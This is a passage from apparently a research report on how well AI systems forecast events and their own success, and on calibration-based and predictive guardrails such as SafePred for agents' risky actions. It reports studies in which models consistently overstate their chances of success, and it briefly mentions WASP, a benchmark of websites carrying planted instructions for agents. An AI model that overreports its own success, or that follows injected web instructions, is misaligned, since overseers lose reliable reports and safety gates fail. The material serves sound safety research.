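If $b = 0$ and $a$ is above 1, every forecast moves away from 50%. This is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/a$. With $a = 2$, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2%.

Metaculus found that this kind of recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. However, Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite small gains for another model in preliminary tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a correction fitted to one model will work for its successor.

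This correction could do harm if applied to forecasts about an agent's risky actions. With $a = 2$, a 2% forecast of permanent data loss becomes 0.04%. That adjustment might be right on average for elections and share prices but badly wrong for deletions on an unfamiliar platform.

Many forecasting systems avoid very small probabilities. Murphy's agent can't submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%, and 38% of the prizewinners in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament used some such limit. These limits are sensible in a tournament, where one confident mistake can badly hurt a score, and the Brier score hardly penalises them. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and the forecaster says 2%, this adds only $(0.02-0.001)^2$, or about 0.0004, to the expected loss. But for a gate, a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 50 may call for different decisions. A high leaderboard rank is therefore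 little evidence that a system can tell such risks apart.

### Are the systems forecasting or copying the market?

For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Some models just repeat it. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It also notes that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

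Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the displayed price would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions as of 11 August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Dominus also tested 527 entries that had enough resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

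The benchmark's operators ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. This shows that everyone's score depends heavily on the market price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so it doesn't show that the comparison favours AI.

Systems that search well depend less on the price. On 76 past market questions, Alur and colleagues obtained these Brier scores:

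| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with its own searches | 0.085 |
| Model with its own searches and market price | 0.075 |

The system therefore found information that the price did not contain, unless leakage explains the gain. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of their search results revealed something from after the forecast date. They also built a harder test from 322 heavily traded markets, asking about each at five dates. The market was more accurate on this test, scoring 0.111 against the system's 0.126, but a combination of the two was better than either.

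Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were more confident than both the system and the market, and they were right.

There is no market price for the chance that a particular command will destroy a company's data. An agent therefore lacks the most useful input that forecasters receive on ForecastBench, and the scores for forecasts made without market prices are a better guide to how well it would predict such an outcome.

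### An old human baseline and many entries

The human forecasts in the comparison come from one exercise in July 2024 with 39 superforecasters. Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research has found that superforecasters do better in teams. AI developers have also had two years to study the question types and the databases behind them.

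The Forecasting Research Institute uses a difficulty adjustment to make up for the lack of shared questions. Forecasters in general gain more on the market when the price is near 50%, so a different mix of questions could distort the adjusted scores. Dominus checked this by reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the wider pool, and their adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. That answers the objection about the mix of questions, but not the one that people might do better today or in teams. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

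Comparing the published index across dates can also be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The whole scale shifted because the pool of questions had become harder for the market to predict.

With hundreds of entries, some will do well by luck, a concern that superforecasters raised in a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries might really be no better or worse than the market price, and that chance alone would make about two of them look better. Two entries did look better, Cassi and the superforecasters, but other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so they weren't picked from the 527 entries for their results. Luck is also a poor explanation for 17 submissions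 beating the superforecasters on dataset questions, although some share a developer and so aren't independent.

### Tournaments with fresh human forecasts

The best answer to most of these objections is a contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions at the same time. Metaculus runs one and hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals faced the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus reports an average score of −1.25 for the bots (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025.

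*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to −0.26 in the next tournament, far too small to distinguish from chance. When everyone was ranked separately, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Bots had held only one of the top ten places in spring.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes another Metaculus contest, in which AI systems held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but now considers them close. (De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.)

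Taken together, these contests make the parity finding credible, even though ForecastBench alone would not establish it. They don't settle which side is ahead.

### Why world events are a favourable case

World events that happen after a model's training usually resemble earlier ones. Someone forecasting an interest-rate decision, for example, can count how often the central bank has surprised the market. These similar past cases are called a reference class. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider their outcomes nearly certain.

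AI progress may be an exception. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied on past rates in a field where those rates no longer held.

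An agent also has to forecast what will happen *if* it takes an action, whereas a ForecastBench forecaster only watches events. Alexander spoke with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute about questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The staff thought the systems had probably improved since, but were still behind top superforecasters.

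Even a correct conditional forecast may not describe the effect of an action. If administrators usually delete a volume only after its disk has started to fail, data loss will be common after deletions, even though the deletions may not have caused it. An agent deciding whether to delete a healthy volume needs to know the causal effect of deleting it.

In the real world, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Alexander reports that the institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and play on. This would let them score causal forecasts directly, though the scores would be informative about real-world forecasting only if skill in the game predicts skill outside it.

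### Laboratory experiments

Predicting an experiment's result is closer to an agent's problem, because a scientist intervenes and then observes what happens. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks. The researchers disabled web search so that the models could not look up the results.

Each task describes the set-up and measurements and asks for the outcome. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice. Others ask for a number, which must fall within a range set by experts, or for a written explanation, which a language model grades against the experts' criteria.

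The researchers tested 15 models:

- **OpenAI:** o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- **Others:** Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of Qwen 3, and DeepSeek v3

The models gave the right answer in 14% to 26% of the tasks. Human experts working in their own subfields were right in about 20%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks alone would give an overall accuracy of about 10% to 13%, if each has a single correct option. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so later ones may well be more accurate.

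The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Their ratings of confidence and difficulty tracked their accuracy hardly any better.

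In this report's terms, the test measures discrimination rather than calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a predicted frequency. Sehwag and colleagues call the result a failure of calibration, but recalibration can't fix poor discrimination.

At most about a fifth of the experts' answers can have been in the most predictable group, where their accuracy was 80%, because their average was about 20% and their minimum was near 5%. Experts could therefore have reliably predicted the results of some experiments, but most experiments would still have needed a laboratory.

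The models were more accurate on tasks that the experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own ratings did not show which tasks were easier for them. This suggests that the questions contained at least some signs of how predictable the tasks were.

Extra information did not make the models better at judging their own answers either. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but stated confidence stayed roughly the same. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most became less accurate. An agent preparing for an unfamiliar action may therefore benefit from reading the documentation, but reasoning from memory could make its predictions less accurate.

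### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers control exactly what data a model is trained on. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the weather from current conditions. One version learned from all the records from 1979 to 2015, and another from the same records without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. The researchers tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

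The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms. When one was coming, it kept predicting a much weaker storm, of about Category 2. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this failure.

Other versions were trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. FourCastNet could apparently generalize from strong storms in other regions, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

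FourCastNet gives a single forecast instead of a range of probabilities, so the study can't show whether its confidence would have fallen. Forecasters often get a range by running a model from many slightly different starting conditions. That probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because every run would use a network trained only on weaker storms.

### Untried genetic changes

Biologists can turn individual genes in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations to test them all, so several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the results. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven such models with very simple methods.

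In one test, the models had data on the effects of changing each of 100 genes alone and half of 124 pairs, and had to predict the effects of changing the other pairs. None of the deep learning models did better than adding the effects of the two single changes. They were also poor at finding pairs whose combined effect differs from that sum, which is what a biologist would most want to know. In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that were not changed in the training data. None consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average effect of the changes in the training data.

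Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Most genes barely react to most changes. If 50 out of 5,000 genes respond in an unusual way, a method that predicts the average for everything can have a small overall error and still miss all 50. Miller and colleagues argued in a 2025 reply that common measures have this weakness, and that deep models beat uninformative methods on measures that reward finding the specific response.

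Both sides may be partly right, since a model can contain real information about an untried change and still do no better than simple addition on the usual measure. An agent's forecasts of harm should also be tested against a simple rule, such as "this command causes damage as often as similar commands have", and should at least beat it. The test should give enough weight to the rare cases where that rule fails.

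### Which kinds of novelty the systems handle

| Test | What was new | What could guide the forecast | Result | Did confidence fall with accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events | The date | Base rates, news and often a market price | About level with strong human forecasters | Not enough when the system could not search |
| Laboratory experiments | The particular experiment | Published science | 14–26% correct, experts about 20% | No |
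| Strong storms missing everywhere | The intensity | Weaker storms | Forecasts far too weak | The model stated no confidence |
| Strong storms missing in one region | The place | Strong storms elsewhere | Some skill | The model stated no confidence |
| Genetic changes | The gene or the pair | Effects of other changes | No better than simple methods on common measures | The study scored single predictions |

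The systems did best when the new case resembled many old ones or when they could look up current information. Under those conditions, they could handle cases that were new only in date, and could partly handle cases from new places. They did badly when the outcome fell outside the range of the training data, or when it depended on an interaction that could not be predicted from the separate parts.

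These systems differ too much for a comparison to isolate the cause. FourCastNet and the gene models are not language models, and a large language model has at least read about Category 5 hurricanes. Still, the storm result suggests a plausible danger for agents. If an agent's training contains many small, recoverable mistakes and almost no disasters, it may recognise that an action could go wrong but expect the loss to be small and recoverable.

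The models' confidence did not reliably predict their failures in the two tests that could measure this. The experts' ratings in SciPredict suggest it would be better to have someone who knows the field judge whether the outcome is predictable at all before anyone relies on the model's confidence.

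## Whether agents foresee their own success and failure

Many software tasks have automatic tests that show whether the work succeeded, so an agent's forecast of its own success is easy to check. Researchers have asked models for a probability of success before, during and after these tasks. Models available up to early 2026 nearly always greatly overestimated how often they succeeded. The few evaluations of newer models give mixed results.

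### Estimates before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model stated the chance that it would solve a task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before forecasting.

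Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were worse at ranking the tasks than several Llama and GPT models.

### How optimism turns a sensible rule into losses

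In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model could decline any contract. If it accepted, a correct solution earned one dollar and a wrong one cost one dollar.

If success earns $G$, failure costs $L$ and the chance of success is $p$, accepting pays on average when $pG > (1-p)L$. A model that wants to maximise its average profit should therefore accept when

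$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

When an agent stands to win or lose one dollar on a contract, the cutoff is 50%. Suppose it is offered ten contracts, with an 80% chance of success on five and a 20% chance on the other five, but it believes the chances are 95% and 60%. The table shows what happens when it applies the rule correctly to these beliefs.

| Cost of a failure | Cutoff | Contracts accepted | Profit the agent expects | True average profit | Profit with accurate estimates |
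|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 50% | All ten | 5.50 dollars | 0 | 3 dollars |
| 9 dollars | 90% | The five easier ones | 2.50 dollars | −5 dollars | 0 (declines all) |

The agent ranks the contracts perfectly and applies a stricter rule as failure becomes more expensive, but it still loses money. If the agent's estimates are always inflated in the same way, a higher cutoff solves the problem. In the first case, the agent would earn the full three dollars by accepting only contracts with a stated chance of success above 75%.

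In the experiment, half of the contracts came from tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and half from tasks that every one had failed. On average, a model that could tell the two kinds apart would earn 50 cents per contract, while one that accepted every contract would earn nothing. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the models could learn from them.

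GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time and began to make money, although it ranked the tasks no better than before. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved mainly by declining more often. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

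Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their beliefs. In nearly all decisions, the model accepted if its stated chance of success was above a consistent cutoff, which could depend on how much money it had made so far. The researchers also inferred from these cutoffs how much each model valued money, and found that every model valued more money over less. This finding adds little, because any cutoff $c$ between 0 and 1 implies it. At such a cutoff, the next dollar is worth $(1-c)/c$ times as much as the last one, which is always positive.

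The cutoffs were high enough to imply that all the models were averse to risk. A cutoff of 70%, for example, would mean that each further dollar is worth only 43% as much as the one before, which is a strange way to value single dollars. The models may instead have been discounting their own stated estimates, or following the prompt, which told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Either way, their decision rule was reasonable, and the losses came from errors in their estimates.

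### Estimates during the work

On a longer task, an agent has time to notice that the work is going badly. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had five OpenAI and five Claude models fix bugs in real software projects, using 499 tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success again after each one.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. But it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and late in the work their AUROC, which measures this ranking, was lower than at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.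 For four of the ten models, a final estimate after submitting the work ranked the tasks significantly better than the estimate at the first step.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite drift. They used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. A separate copy of each model read the record of the work at three points and estimated the chance of success.

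These estimates fell as the work went on, with Claude's average dropping from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which time it was too pessimistic. But the estimates fell about as much for runs that would succeed as for runs that would fail, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successful ones. A rule that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful and failing runs alike. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

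The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues got their estimates from the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues got theirs from a separate copy that read the work partway through, when it naturally looks incomplete. The models and tasks also differed. In both studies, changes in confidence during the work predicted the result poorly.

### Why a review can do worse than a forecast

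Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before the work began and after it finished. Beforehand, the estimating copy could read the project's files but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution. In one version of the later estimate, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex: average | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: average | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: average | AUROC |
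|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| Ordinary review afterwards | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did, although it used less information. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the early estimate was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting and had no way to look it up. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

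None of the differences between early and late estimates is statistically significant. GPT's early estimate has an AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), and the interval for its later review is 0.46 to 0.70. Early estimates did better in all three models, but Gemini's difference is only 0.02, and the three results are not independent because the models attempted the same 100 tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work did not clearly help.

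Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced calibration error in every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. These reviews cost 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that looked reasonable but failed. The reviewer looking for bugs traced what happened to the new data, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

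The prompt may have improved calibration simply by lowering every estimate. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failed ones. Ordinary recalibration worked far better than the prompt, reducing the calibration error to 0.01, but the recalibrated forecasts still barely distinguish solutions that work from those that fail (AUROC 0.58). Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed solutions and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failed solutions suggest that the bug search found real problems, but these differences are not significant either (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

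Even the best reviews would have been a poor basis for accepting work. The reviews that looked for bugs had Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, where lower is better. Always stating each model's actual success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A developer could estimate that rate roughly from a small trial.

Asking several models for a second opinion didn't solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

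### High confidence about a hidden fact

A software agent can often run a test to learn whether its work succeeded, but other facts stay hidden while it acts, such as whether live software shares a storage volume. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) studied beliefs about a hidden fact using a modified form of chess. Each player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal, and the game software recorded which piece actually was.

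The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. It captured 62 pieces after giving each at least a 50% chance of being royal. One of those pieces was royal (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was about seven times as high as if it had given every enemy piece the same probability.

A better player might not have found the royal piece either. No predictor that Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal records, reliably beat equal probabilities once the rules no longer gave away the answer. The opponent changed which piece was royal at nearly random times. A piece open to capture is also less likely than others to be royal, which lowers the hit rate. The model's error was its confidence, since it could always have assigned equal probabilities.

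Other models did better. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, Gemini 3 Flash with more room to reason in 4 of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. These samples are so small that only the best and worst results clearly differ. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, so its result in the game may partly reflect a known weakness.

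Joshi argues against this explanation because about 99% of the model's excess error came from its high-confidence captures. But squared errors are large only where the stated probability is high, so an overconfident model would show much of this pattern in any game. The model also did worse on ordinary turns than it would have by assigning equal probabilities.

Joshi tested one unusual game against one fixed opponent and has no evidence that the results predict behaviour elsewhere, so the figure of 1 in 62 shouldn't be applied to other models or tasks. The experiment does show that a model can state high confidence about something it has no means of knowing, and that a threshold on stated confidence would not block the resulting action. Success can also hide the error. In one game, the model gave one piece a 70% probability of being royal, another 20%, and a third no probability. It captured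 the third for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

### What tools do to confidence

An agent's tools can also change how confident it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*The Confidence Dichotomy*, 2026) compared a three-billion-parameter model with and without tools, and measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong under every set-up. Training the model to use a search tool raised this average from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions and from 86% to 97% on another. Training it to run code lowered the average from about 97% to between 87% and 89% on three sets of mathematics problems.

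The researchers' explanation is that code can fail visibly, for instance with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. The comparison is imperfect because the two tools were tested on different kinds of question. Still, the result is a reason for caution about agents that check a platform's documentation before a risky action, since a page about a similar platform could make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

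Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to report their confidence more accurately. The RLCR reward, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty, produced low calibration errors but cut the smallest model's accuracy on one set of questions from 43% to 22%. Under this reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, earns on average only 0.01 more than a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence, which earns 0. The reward therefore gave little incentive to try hard questions.

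Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers further apart. With stated confidence $q$, a correct answer earns $1+\beta_1(1-(1-q)^2)$ and a wrong one earns $-\beta_2 q^2$. If the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both equal $\beta$, stating the true chance $p$ of being correct still maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is $p+\beta p^2$, so an answer with a 10% chance of being correct now earns more than 0.1 on average.

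With this reward, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, and calibration improved on questions from outside the training sets. On SimpleQA Verified, the calibration error of three models fell from 0.61 to 0.19, from 0.44 to 0.15 and from 0.29 to 0.11. Calibration also improved when live web search replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia used in training. But these were still short factual questions, so the task differed only modestly from training. An agent trained in the same way to use code still had calibration errors above 0.5 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. All the models were small, with three to seven billion parameters.

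### Reading confidence from the whole run

Developers can train the agent's own estimate on the results of its runs, as Hathidara did, or fit a separate predictor to records of past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 numbers for each run from the token probabilities of all its steps. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how confident the agent was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, turns them into a probability of success. They chose a simple model because records of agent runs are hard to collect, and a larger network would overfit a few hundred of them.

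The method greatly improved calibration on hard tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, the agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.656, compared with 0.031 for the fitted predictor. AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successful runs from failed ones, rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from lowering the estimates. A language model judged which runs had succeeded and disagreed with human experts in 5% to 10% of the cases checked, so an error as small as 0.031 is within the uncertainty of the labels.

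A gate for new situations needs a predictor that works on tasks it wasn't fitted to. The table compares predictors fitted to other tasks with predictors fitted to the test tasks.

| Fitted to | Tested on | ECE, fitted to other tasks | ECE, fitted to the same tasks | AUROC, fitted to other tasks | AUROC, fitted to the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts, several steps) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
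| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA (planning and tool use) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The predictor carried over well between two sets of factual questions but failed badly when moved from exams to HLE. It ranked the HLE runs as well as a predictor fitted to HLE did, so only the level of its estimates was wrong, probably because the agent succeeded much less often on HLE than on the exams. A few dozen labelled runs on the new kind of task might correct such an error.

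The GAIA result is the most encouraging, because a predictor fitted without any GAIA runs was better calibrated than one fitted to them. But its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. It avoided large errors but gave little information about which runs would succeed. Calling it a universal reliability layer, as Zhang and colleagues do, is premature on this evidence.

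In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tested the method separately on command-line, database and Python tasks, with three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method ranked runs better than recalibrated token probabilities did in all nine combinations of model and task. Predictors that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while choosing an action) did better still, and the best one in each combination had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each predictor on the same kind of task, so their results don't show whether the advantage would hold on other kinds.

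Both methods score a run once it is over, which is too late to prevent damage. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that internal signals can also give some warning. A coding agent's activations partly predicted the outcome of edits it had not yet made, though the signal weakened for edits further ahead and levelled off at about 25 steps. Customers of commercial models usually can't use such methods because they don't have access to the model's internals.

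### Has the bias shrunk in newer models?

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of settling each of these, but it settled nine (10.3%).

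The model ranked the conjectures much better than it estimated its chances of settling them, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 3 of the 61 conjectures it had given less than a 70% chance, and 6 of the other 26. Some of the nine successes shared an argument, so they are not fully independent. The request for 100 conjectures it could probably settle may also have inflated the estimates, because if the model didn't know of that many, it could fill the list only by overstating its chances.

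The errors were smaller on more ordinary work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they attempted command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two much smaller models were overconfident by 22 to 24 points and 38 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder of the two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell.

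*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the closest comparison between older and newer models. It used ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own, by more than 10 points. In the paper's main experiments, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents usually expected tasks to take longer than they did.

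The bias has therefore shrunk or reversed in some newer models, but not in all. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. For a developer, the reversal between two Claude models is as much of a problem as the bias itself. Subtracting 20 points from Opus 4.8's predictions on ProgramBench would roughly correct them, but doing the same for Opus 5 would leave its predictions more than 30 points too low.

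## Predicting what an action will do before taking it

A forecast of success gives one number for a whole run, but someone deciding whether to allow a deletion needs to know what that particular action would change. An agent can look ahead with a world model, which predicts the state an action would lead to. For the deletion, it might predict that the volume disappears, the live website starts returning errors and no backup remains.

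Foresight of this kind works as a loop. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and a judge compares that state with the safety rules. If the state is acceptable, the agent acts. If not, the agent revises its proposal and the check repeats. The loop can fail if the prediction is wrong, if the judge overlooks a harm in a correct prediction, or if the agent responds badly to a correct warning.

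### Language models that predict the state of a computer

Language models can act as world models for computers because they were trained on a great deal of text about how programs and web pages respond to commands. WebDreamer, an early system of this kind, predicts what a web page will look like after an action and uses that prediction to choose actions that advance the task. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety.

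One example is an agent that upgrades Python for a whole computer to get one project running. The upgrade itself succeeds, but the package manager and other services depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A check of the command alone would probably pass it as a routine upgrade.

SafePred gives a language model a text description of the screen, along with the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the most recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts what will change on the screen in the short term and how the action will affect the task in the long term, including whether it will create an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes a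 different action. The score is not a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it.

### How errors build up

The long-term prediction in SafePred is a direct judgement about the future. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate the steps in between, because each simulated step would start from the previous prediction instead of the real screen. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, the chance that all of the first $h$ predictions are correct is

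$$P(\text{all correct}) = a^h.$$

If a system predicts each step with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that all its predictions are correct is about 74% after six steps and 36% after twenty. Keeping that chance at 95% over six steps would take about 99.1% accuracy at each step.

Errors are often not independent. A model that misunderstands one rule of a platform may be wrong at every step there and right at every step elsewhere, in which case 95% of its six-step predictions would still be fully correct. The general formula multiplies the accuracy at each step *given that all earlier predictions were correct*. After the first mistake, the model continues from a state that doesn't exist, and its later predictions may become increasingly inaccurate.

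Language models still rarely predict the exact result of a command that changes something. In EnvSimBench, a strict test of tool emulation, leading models predicted the new state exactly in 10–23% of such cases. Even at 23%, three predictions in a row would all be correct only about 1% of the time, if errors were independent.

### The case for predictive guardrails

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o operating the computer and Qwen3-Max making the predictions. OS-Harm covers desktop programs, and WASP covers websites on which an attacker has planted instructions for the agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policy and the percentage it completed.

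| Protection | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting their results | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

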